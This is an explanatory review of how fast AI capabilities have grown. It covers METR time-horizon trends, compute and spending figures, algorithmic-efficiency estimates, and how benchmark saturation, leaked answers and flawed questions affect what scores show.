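# Rapid AI progress: what experts agree on and how they dispute where it leads

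## What is agreed and what is in dispute

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly since 2019 on researchers' tests, and the companies that build these systems have used fast-growing amounts of computing power to make those improvements. Most experts accept this, including many who distrust the AI industry's claims, but experts disagree, often sharply, about what happens next.

Experts widely agree that measured AI capabilities, and the resources that go into them, have grown quickly since 2019. This agreement concerns only the past. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, described capabilities as "improving rapidly but unevenly". For example, systems that could answer expert-level science questions still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. The review is good evidence of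 broad agreement, but its disclaimer notes that it need not represent the view of any one contributor, so individual contributors may not endorse every sentence.

People debating AI in public often treat this claim and three others as one. The continuation claim is that the measured trends will continue at about their present pace or faster. The transfer claim is that gains on tests produce matching gains in real work and in the economy. The generality claim is that continued gains of the present kind will amount to general intelligence. A skeptic here is someone who publicly doubts at least one of these three claims. Many skeptics accept the shared assessment.

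### How the systems work

Most of these systems are language models, programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and produce new text, including computer code. Each is built on a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. During training, when the network makes an error on an example, an algorithm adjusts those strengths slightly to make the error less likely. Repeating this over an enormous number of examples gives the network skills that programmers did not write in by hand.

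Training takes a great deal of computing power, or compute. Researchers measure the compute used in a training run by counting floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Engineers also rate chips in FLOP per second, which is a speed rather than a total.

Until about 2024, developers improved their models mainly by making them larger and training them on more data. Bengio and colleagues found that more of the later improvement came from further training after the initial stage and from extra compute when the model is used. A reasoning model depends on both. It writes out intermediate steps before giving a final answer, which takes more compute per question. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a programmer's command line, that carries out a series of actions toward a goal with little human supervision.

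Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The easiest tasks to score are those whose results a program can check, and these verifiable tasks are also useful for training. In reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt (does the code pass its tests, is the answer correct), and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to the successes. The method suits programming and mathematics, but it is much harder to use where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a new direction for research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes this limit in its summary of an account by MIT Technology Review.

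Companies have also chosen to push hardest on code. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July 2026, Wiblin said this makes commercial sense because programmers are expensive, so the market for a machine that programs is large, and because better programming speeds up the companies' own research. We should therefore expect AI to improve fastest at coding, which makes coding a poor guide to the average rate of progress.

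### Doubling times

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the best-known of those curves in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The curve tracks each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model is predicted to complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs, and the tasks come mostly from software engineering. METR (2026) estimated that the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months.

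A doubling time is the time that a steadily compounding quantity takes to double. To turn it into yearly growth, count how many doublings fit into twelve months and multiply by two that many times. If the doubling time is *d* months, then

growth factor per year = 2^(12/*d*)

With *d* = 7, the quantity doubles about 1.7 times in a year, which is about 3.3-fold growth. With *d* = 3.6, it doubles about 3.3 times, which is about 10-fold growth.

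| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 102 times |

Small differences in the pace of progress soon produce large differences in what AI models can do. Suppose the best models can now do tasks that take a person one working week. If that task length doubles every seven months, it will reach about 11 working weeks in two years. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach 102, or roughly two years of a person's work. METR has observed both doubling times, the slower one over the long run and the faster one recently, and nobody can tell from the data so far which will hold.

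The horizon measures the length of tasks a model can complete, so a model whose horizon has doubled is not necessarily twice as capable. Lewis (2026) argued in *General capability* that capability has no scale on which each extra unit always represents the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree represents the same increase in temperature. If that is right, nobody can check the claim that "AI is improving exponentially" until it names the quantity that is improving. The objection does not affect the shared assessment, which concerns only what people have measured.

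AI has advanced a great deal since 2019. The blog post *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* describes GPT-2, which OpenAI released in February of that year, as "barely able to fumble its way through a coherent paragraph", and METR estimates the model's time horizon at two seconds. The leading models of December 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, write and test long programs as agents. Earlier in the year, Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote 80% of the code it was adding to its own software, and an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Faisal, citing The Information, reported that recent models can finish software tasks that take a person about a working week. Forty hours is 72,000 times GPT-2's two seconds, which amounts to about 16 doublings in less than eight years. The forty-hour figure is uncertain, because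 as of January 2026 METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. But even if the true figure were a quarter of that, there would still have been about 14 doublings.

### Accepting the curve and doubting the claims

Someone can accept every point on METR's chart and still reject the continuation claim, because growth that looks exponential may be the early part of a curve that later flattens. METR's explanatory page for the chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, says that an exponential fits the data well and that METR had seen no sign of slowing. It also says that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, and that tiny differences in the data would put the ceiling in wildly different places. An argument for a slowdown therefore needs a reason from outside the chart. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*,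 written after METR's update of January 2026, argued that the recent speed came from reinforcement learning while it was still a small part of companies' compute spending. Once it became a sizable part, in 2026 or 2027, the pace would probably drop. The November figure of 3.6 months shows no such drop so far. Although the post predicted a slowdown, it also suggested, based on the current rate, that artificial general intelligence might be only about three years away.

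Others might expect the curve to keep rising but reject the transfer claim. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. The people who set the times were new to each task, and someone who knew the project might have needed far less time. METR therefore warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a professional's eight-hour day. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) called the systems impressive and then compared horizons of METR's kind with OpenAI's figures for research work inside the company. At 80% reliability, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long, though the ratio is rough because Naam had to infer those horizons from other test scores. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard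 the group expects of its employees, including the two that ranked highest on Epoch's index of AI capability, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

A person can accept the other two claims and still reject the generality claim. On this view, AI could keep improving and change whole industries but still lack something that general intelligence requires. Wiblin named some candidates: coping with situations far from anything in the training data, learning from few examples as people do, and original insight. Much depends on whether training on code and mathematics also makes a model better at other things. If that effect is weak, Wiblin argued, the result would be AI that is superhuman at programming but still mediocre at running a small business. Wiblin knew of no published measurement of the effect's size.

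Some of the claims depend on one another. Someone who thinks AI will never do well outside checkable tasks can hardly accept the generality claim, since general intelligence on any definition includes a good deal of messy work. But one can believe that enough further progress would produce general intelligence and still expect progress to run out first.

### What "general intelligence" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches capable humans across nearly all intellectual work, but definitions vary and there is no agreed test for it. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which leaves out anything the economy does not pay for. Wiblin would take AI managers running shops at a profit, in competition with human managers, as a sign that AGI was close, but Wiblin's forecast was about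 something narrower, the full automation of AI research.

Surveys of AI researchers often ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) rather than AGI. HLMI exists when machines can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is stricter than most definitions of AGI, since it includes physical work such as plumbing and excludes a machine that does a job well but costs twice a human's wage. It requires only that machines could do the work, whether or not employers use them. Two experts who give dates ten years apart may therefore agree about the technology but be answering different questions.

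### Why a layperson should keep the claims apart

People often share METR's chart to make a point about the future. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says the subtext of many such posts is that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. That conclusion depends on all of the continuation claim and most of the transfer claim, and the chart doesn't establish either. Readers who know that serious experts accept the chart may easily assume that those experts accept the conclusion too.

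Experts have earned more trust on how fast AI has progressed than on where it leads. Outsiders can check the record of progress. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous blog post from November 2026, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons of individual models changed a good deal more. No one can check a forecast until its date arrives, and knowing the record well is only limited help in making one. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described a January 2026 forecast, based on METR's own data, with a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year. By early March, METR's estimate for a new model was already about 12 hours, up from five, and Cotra, who by then worked at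 METR, judged the forecast much too conservative.

That error was an underestimate, and the next one could be an overestimate. Wiblin found that some people in the AI industry thought superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) might arrive in 2028, while others thought it was 15 to 25 years away. When an expert from either group says that progress has been fast, a layperson has good reason to believe it. When the same expert gives a date, it is worth asking which of the three claims the date depends on and what evidence, apart from the curve, supports that claim.

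## How fast computing power and spending have grown

AI companies buy chips, build data centers and hire researchers. Outsiders can check spending and chips more easily than other inputs because they appear in company accounts. Better algorithms and training data may explain much of the progress, but nobody has measured them well. The table ranks the main inputs from best to worst measured. Most of its figures come from *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated on November 5, 2026.

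| Input | Who measures it, and from what | Growth per year | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips and data centers | The companies, in their accounts | About 1.7 times at the largest cloud companies | Small for listed companies, larger for private ones |
| Computing power of chips sold | Epoch AI, from financial reports and analysts' estimates | 2.5 times since 2024 | Moderate, since chipmakers often keep exact sales secret |
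| Chip performance per dollar | Epoch AI, from chip specifications and prices | 1.49 times since 2023 | Moderate, since gains come in jumps |
| Training compute of leading language models | Epoch AI, from technical papers, hardware details and test scores | 5 times since 2020 | Trend: 4 to 6 times. Single models: off by a factor of 3 to 31 |
| Cost of a leading training run | Epoch AI, from training compute and chip prices | 3.5 times | Includes the errors in training compute |
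| Algorithmic efficiency | Several research groups, from test scores and small experiments | Often given as 3 times | Very large: perhaps 2 to 50 times |
| Research effort | A few researchers, mainly from one company's staff numbers | Almost 2 times | Unknown |
| Data quality | Hardly anyone | No agreed unit | Unknown |

### Chips, data centers and money

Epoch AI adds up different makes of chip by converting them into H100-equivalents, or multiples of Nvidia's H100, the chip behind much of the AI boom of 2023. The conversion uses each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The sales figures are partly estimated because companies often do not publish exact numbers, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* noted in January 2026.

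On this measure, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew about six times, after the release of ChatGPT set off a rush to buy Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Earlier reports gave a faster rate. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months*, a January 2026 summary of Epoch's data, put growth at 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The two figures are compatible because the older one includes the surge of 2023 and measures the world's total capacity, while the newer one measures each quarter's additions.

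Epoch AI tracks large data centers through satellite images and building permits. The largest one known in November 2026, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity of the largest known site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

It is harder to tell how much of this capacity each AI developer uses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) started from OpenAI's disclosure that its data centers drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted the last figure into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, using the power needs of Nvidia's chips. A second estimate, based on press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, was close to the first. Epoch AI had much less evidence for Google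 DeepMind. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI chips, and Epoch AI guessed that DeepMind used slightly under half of them.

Spending has risen about as steeply. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, as of December 3, 2026, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. The industry's capital spending was on course to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output.

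Part of the growth comes from better chips. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought, on average, about 49% more performance each year, after inflation. But performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Even these well-measured growth rates depend on the unit used. Peak arithmetic speed does not account for memory or the links between chips, which matter a great deal when a finished model answers questions or works as an agent. When Epoch AI included both, it found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while ordinary computing capacity had grown 2.6 times.

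### How to estimate one model's training compute

Some developers publish the compute they used to train a model. For the others, Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out two main methods.

The first method counts operations. A model's parameters are the adjustable strengths of its connections, and a token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which the model reads text. To process one token, the network performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This gives a simple formula:

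training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a training compute of 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, and Epoch AI lists the model at 3.1 × 10^23. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only those active parameters.

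The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilization

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. In large training runs it is usually 30–50%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. OpenAI reported that its image model ImageGPT took about 2,500 days of work by a single V100, an older Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second. OpenAI did not publish the utilization, so Epoch assumed 30%, which gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. At 50%, the estimate would be two-thirds higher.

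The two methods can check each other. At the speed and utilization assumed for ImageGPT, GPT-3's training would have taken about 97,000 chip-days, or 1,000 chips running for a little over three months. If OpenAI had owned only 100 such chips, some part of the estimate would have to be wrong.

Developers often disclose neither a model's size nor the hardware used to train it. Epoch based its compute figure for GPT-4 on rough estimates of the hardware and training time, drawn from secondhand reports. For some other models, its researchers estimate compute from benchmark scores. They fit a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then read off how much compute would explain the new model's scores. This assumes that the new model's developer used compute about as efficiently as the others did. Because these estimates are derived from scores, they can't serve as evidence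 that more compute raises scores, and Epoch advises researchers to exclude them when studying that question.

Epoch grades each estimate by how certain it is. Nine times in ten, a "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one, such as the figure for GPT-4, within a factor of 31.

### The trend in training compute

Errors that large would ruin a comparison between two rival models, but they matter much less to the trend, because the training compute of the leading language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that it grows fivefold each year, doubling every 5.2 months.

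The growth rate of training compute depends partly on which models one includes. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis *Training compute of frontier AI models* found growth of 9.5 times a year among all notable language models from 2017 to 2024, many of which had started small and were catching up with other kinds of AI. Among the ten largest language models at any time, growth after mid-2020 was about 5 times a year. The analysis also projected forward from GPT-3 at 4 to 5 times a year and got 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, close to Epoch's estimate of 2 × 10^25. This is a weak test of the trend, because the GPT-4 estimate is speculative and was already in the data used to calculate it.

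The figures for the most recent years are the least certain. At 5 times a year, a 10,000-fold rise takes 5.7 years, but almost seven years passed between the start of 2020 and November 2026. The discrepancy is probably due to a lack of new data. In May 2026, Epoch said it had limited information after early 2025 on closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. The largest run in Epoch's published summary is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

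More chips and longer training account for most of the growth. Epoch AI found that since 2018 the speed of the chips in large training runs had grown by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and the length of the runs by 1.53. As a result, the cost of a leading run has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. That fits the other figures, since 3.5 times the money at 1.49 times the performance per dollar buys about 5.2 times the compute. But Epoch works out many of the costs from its compute estimates, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

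The compute used in the final training run is also a less complete measure of the compute used to develop a model than it used to be. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimated that GPT-5's final run in 2025 was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Meanwhile, OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Much of that money pays for experiments, which estimates of training compute usually leave out.

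### Algorithmic efficiency

If a new training method reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. A developer can measure this directly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one team tested each proposed change on a "ladder" of increasingly large models. The team first plotted how the ordinary recipe's error on unseen text fell as compute increased. It then estimated how much compute the ordinary recipe would have needed to match the changed one. If the ordinary recipe would have needed 150 units and the changed recipe used 100, the change improved efficiency by a factor of 1.5.

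Outsiders can rarely run such experiments at full scale, so most infer efficiency from models that companies have already released. Anson Ho described two ways to do this in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI essay. One is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with less and less compute over time, and measure how fast the required compute fell. The other is to fit a statistical model that relates compute, performance and release date.

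The familiar figure of about threefold a year comes from a 2024 paper that Ho co-wrote, which covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the estimate as 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. With updated data, the interval is much wider, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

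Ho is now one of the figure's main critics. The 2024 paper assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time, which is clearly false. Ho reported Parker Whitfill's calculation that correcting this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. The other approach often relies on only a handful of models, and for one level of performance it gave a 30,000-fold improvement in a year. Neither approach fully captures the later stages of training, which have produced much of the recent improvement.

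*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, questioned the apparent agreement among three estimates that put algorithmic progress at roughly 3 to 4 times a year, since one could be right and the others wrong. The first is the 2024 estimate for training, and the second is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The third, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is based on the price of running finished models rather than the compute needed to train them. That paper found that the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year and attributed a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms.

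Newer estimates for training are further apart. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many benchmarks into one scale and estimated 4 or 5 times a year, depending on which Meta model family it used for calibration, with intervals reaching 10. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimated 16 to 60 times a year for matching what an earlier model could do. Ho's own best guess, counting all stages of training, was 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

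*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined where these gains came from. The 2024 estimate implied that efficiency had risen 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The team removed known improvements from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. The improvements it tested accounted for less than a 10-fold gain, and others taken from published research accounted for less than another 10-fold, leaving most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

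The team argues that some improvements help more at larger scale. It compared the transformer, the network design that most language models have used since 2017, with the older LSTM design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If this trend held up to the scale of 2023, the transformer's advantage would be several hundred-fold. The gains the team could explain totaled 3,360-fold, or about 2.1 times a year. Measured on a logarithmic scale, 88% of those gains came from the switch to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data.

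If this is right, much of the apparently steady progress from new ideas came from two old ones, which improved efficiency more as companies bought more compute. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose a company adopts a design that is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, and trains ever larger models with it. Its efficiency would stay at twice that of ordinary transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues calculated that it would grow 63% a year relative to LSTMs.

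The evidence for this account is still limited. The team's largest models had 29 million parameters, about 6,000 times fewer than GPT-3, and Ho objected that the result depends on extending a curve across five orders of magnitude. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models were released.

The uncertainty also affects forecasts that use "effective compute", the product of compute and efficiency. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly growth factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, and rounds the result down to 10. Using Gundlach and colleagues' 2.1 for algorithms gives about 8, and using Ho's best guess of 10 gives about 38. If efficiency rises partly because compute does, a slowdown in compute would also slow efficiency, so forecasters cannot treat the two as separate.

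### Data quality and research effort

Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress is probably better data. Early language models learned from lightly filtered web pages. Developers now filter heavily, add text that other models have written, and pay specialist firms for exercises and expert answers. Ho doubted that algorithms alone could explain a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency. Ho reasoned that at that rate DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, though the two designs are not that different.

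Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026. They trained small models with different combinations of training recipes, from GPT-2's to that of the 2024 model OLMo 2, and text collections, from 2019 to 2025. In these models, better text brought most of the improvement, but they warned that it would be naive to conclude that work on the models themselves had mattered much less. Gundlach and colleagues had put the gain from data at no more than threefold, and called even that figure highly uncertain. A firmer estimate is hard to make because data quality has no unit of its own, so researchers can only train a model on the data and see how well it does.

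The usual measure of research effort is headcount. Ho and Whitfill estimate from OpenAI's staff numbers since November 2022 that AI companies have almost doubled their headcount each year. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), they called the available measures of research inputs and outputs very imperfect. Headcount has become a worse measure since then, because AI agents now do part of the work. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling about every month, but no one knows how many extra researchers that use is equivalent to.

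### What the compute buys

Even skeptics have little reason to dispute the growth in chips, spending and training compute. Many of their arguments depend on it, since anyone who says that AI companies are getting less and less for their money must accept that the companies are spending more. They can accept the growth so far and still doubt that it can last. Most researchers also accept that algorithmic efficiency has improved, but a skeptic can reasonably reject any particular estimate of how fast.

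Increased computing power seems to have improved AI performance considerably so far. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models released from late 2022 to early 2025, using a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. Among the best models, training compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance. The compute used to train the top-scoring model rose about 5,000-fold over the period, while the methods shared by all developers became only 7.5 times as efficient.

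The gain from that compute depends on a model's starting score. In their data, ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. That would raise a score of 50% to about 69%, but a score of 90% only to about 95%. These scores don't measure whether the better model is more useful to an employer.

Some developers also get much more from their compute than others, and results vary widely even within one company. Mertens and colleagues found that, after allowing for release date and developer, models near the top of the range used compute 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom. This is one reason *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended that regulators use training compute only as a first filter. Outsiders can verify training compute, but it is an imperfect guide to a model's risk.

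A model trained with more compute is not always more capable. OpenAI used more compute to train GPT-4.5 than GPT-5, yet GPT-5 beat it on a range of benchmarks, as Bengio and colleagues noted. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI had thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

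## What benchmark scores show

As developers trained models with more compute, test scores rose, often much faster than the people who wrote the tests expected. Most benchmarks therefore become outdated quickly. Researchers publish a test that current models mostly fail, and scores climb for a few years until the best models score too high for the test to be useful in comparing them. This is called saturation.

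### From hard to saturated

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from history to genetics, was the standard test for early language models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces its scores. When MMLU came out in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, while the older GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without cheating. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and differences that small could be due to chance.

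SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems that users reported in public Python software. The model reads the report and the code and writes a fix, which hidden tests check. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about a third of the problems when the benchmark came out in August 2024. By February 2026 the best score had risen only six points in six months, to 80.9%, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. Four months later Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, according to a table of company figures in R&D World (2026).

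Humanity's Last Exam, which MMLU's lead author helped write as a harder successor, still left room for higher scores in June 2026. The best score at its release in early 2025 was 13.4%. Lee put the record at 44.7% in April 2026, and Mythos 5 scored 59% without tools in June.

The hardest of the new tests, from Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, consists of 68 conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check the proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). A low score is weak evidence of slow progress, because each solution is a new mathematical result.

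| Benchmark | Score at release | Best score | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.9% (2020) | 90.2% (2025) | Saturated since 2024 |
| SWE-bench Verified | About 33% (2024) | 95.5% (June 2026) | OpenAI dropped it in February 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.4% (2025) | 59% without tools (June 2026) | Not yet saturated in June 2026 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 3% (2026) | 3% (2026) | Unsaturated |

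Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common saturation is among 60 text benchmarks. For each one they took the gap between the best score and the fifth-best, and divided it by the gap's standard error, which is roughly how far chance alone would move it. If *R* is the result, then

saturation index = e^(−*R*²)

The index runs from near 0, when the gaps between the top models are clear, to near 1, when their scores are too close to tell the models apart. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 88%. The team treats the test as if it had only 100 questions, the square root of the actual number, to keep a few very large tests from dominating the comparison. The standard error is then 4.4 points, *R* is 0.45 and the index is 0.82, which the team counts as high. If the fifth-best model had scored 80%,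 the index would have been 0.02.

On this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, but the count depends a good deal on using the square root. With the full 10,000 questions, the same two-point gap would give an index of practically zero. The team found that the benchmarks ranked in much the same order under either rule, but only 18% stayed in the same one of the five saturation bands, so "nearly half" is a loose estimate.

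A saturated benchmark can't measure further gains, so saturation isn't evidence that AI has stopped improving. Anyone who relies on such a benchmark will underestimate recent progress.

### Which faults matter

Leaked answers are the most serious threat to the claim of rapid progress, because they can raise scores without any gain in skill. Models learn from public web pages, and the SWE-bench problems and their solutions are public. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the benchmark. For at least some problems, all three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or word-for-word details of the task.

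Flawed questions usually lower scores. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and 82 of them (59.4%) had serious faults in the tests or the description. One task required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix under any other name would fail. OpenAI judged such tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person.

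These 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark, so a model with no inside knowledge should have scored no higher than about 84%. Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, leaving only about 22 tasks unsolved, so it passed at least 60 or so of the 82. It may have guessed what the tests checked for, or it may have seen the answers. Either way, the last ten points or so on SWE-bench Verified are poor evidence of better programming.

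Some of the rise is still real. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, in which it found fewer and milder leaks. In R&D World's table, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 58.6% on it and Mythos 5 scored 80.3%. The two companies may have run the test differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult unpublished mathematics problems, allows a more direct check for leaks. OpenAI paid for the collection and has seen 28 of the 48 test problems in its hardest tier, with their solutions, while Epoch AI has withheld the other 20. If access had inflated OpenAI's scores, its models should do better on the 28. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. On the easier tiers, OpenAI has every problem but lacks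 some of the solutions. The model solved 52% of the problems for which OpenAI had solutions and 42% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Its overall score on the hardest tier was 38%. Five months earlier, the record was 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

FrontierMath had many flawed questions too. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* listed 135 corrected problems across all the tiers and 12 removed ones. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reported that fixing the errors raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly the same. The old scores were therefore still a roughly accurate guide to which models were better, though they understated how much mathematics the models could do.

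Scoring rules can change a model's score even more. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi noted that Anthropic considers GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, saturated. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refuses some science questions for safety reasons. The testing company Vals AI gave it 93% when an older Claude model answered the refused questions and 56% when refusals counted as failures, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. Both scores are valid, but comparing two models' scores is meaningless unless both were scored under the same rule.

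Developers can also inflate a model's reported scores without seeing the test answers, by training on similar problems or publishing only favorable results. This threatens the claim of rapid progress because scores then rise faster than the skills they are meant to measure. Hiding the questions may not help much. Akhtar and colleagues found that private tests were about as saturated as public ones, though only four of their 60 tests were private. Epoch AI reduces selective publishing by running many tests itself and reporting every result. It also sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune to benchmarks more aggressively than other developers.

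Tuning to one test would not explain why models also improved on tests released later. If developers tune models to whole kinds of task, that could explain part of the rise, and most benchmarks consist of tasks with verifiable answers. Gains on these tasks can be real and still be a poor guide to performance on other tasks. Lee expects the gap between the abilities researchers can measure and the ones people care about to widen as models take on longer work. This is mainly a problem for the claim that benchmark gains transfer to other tasks.

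### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

No single benchmark covers the whole period. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, and every recent model would get nearly full marks on the tests of 2019. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins 41 benchmarks into one scale, using a method from school testing that compares students who sat different exams. Epoch AI gives each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*:

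expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score changes on either side of that point.

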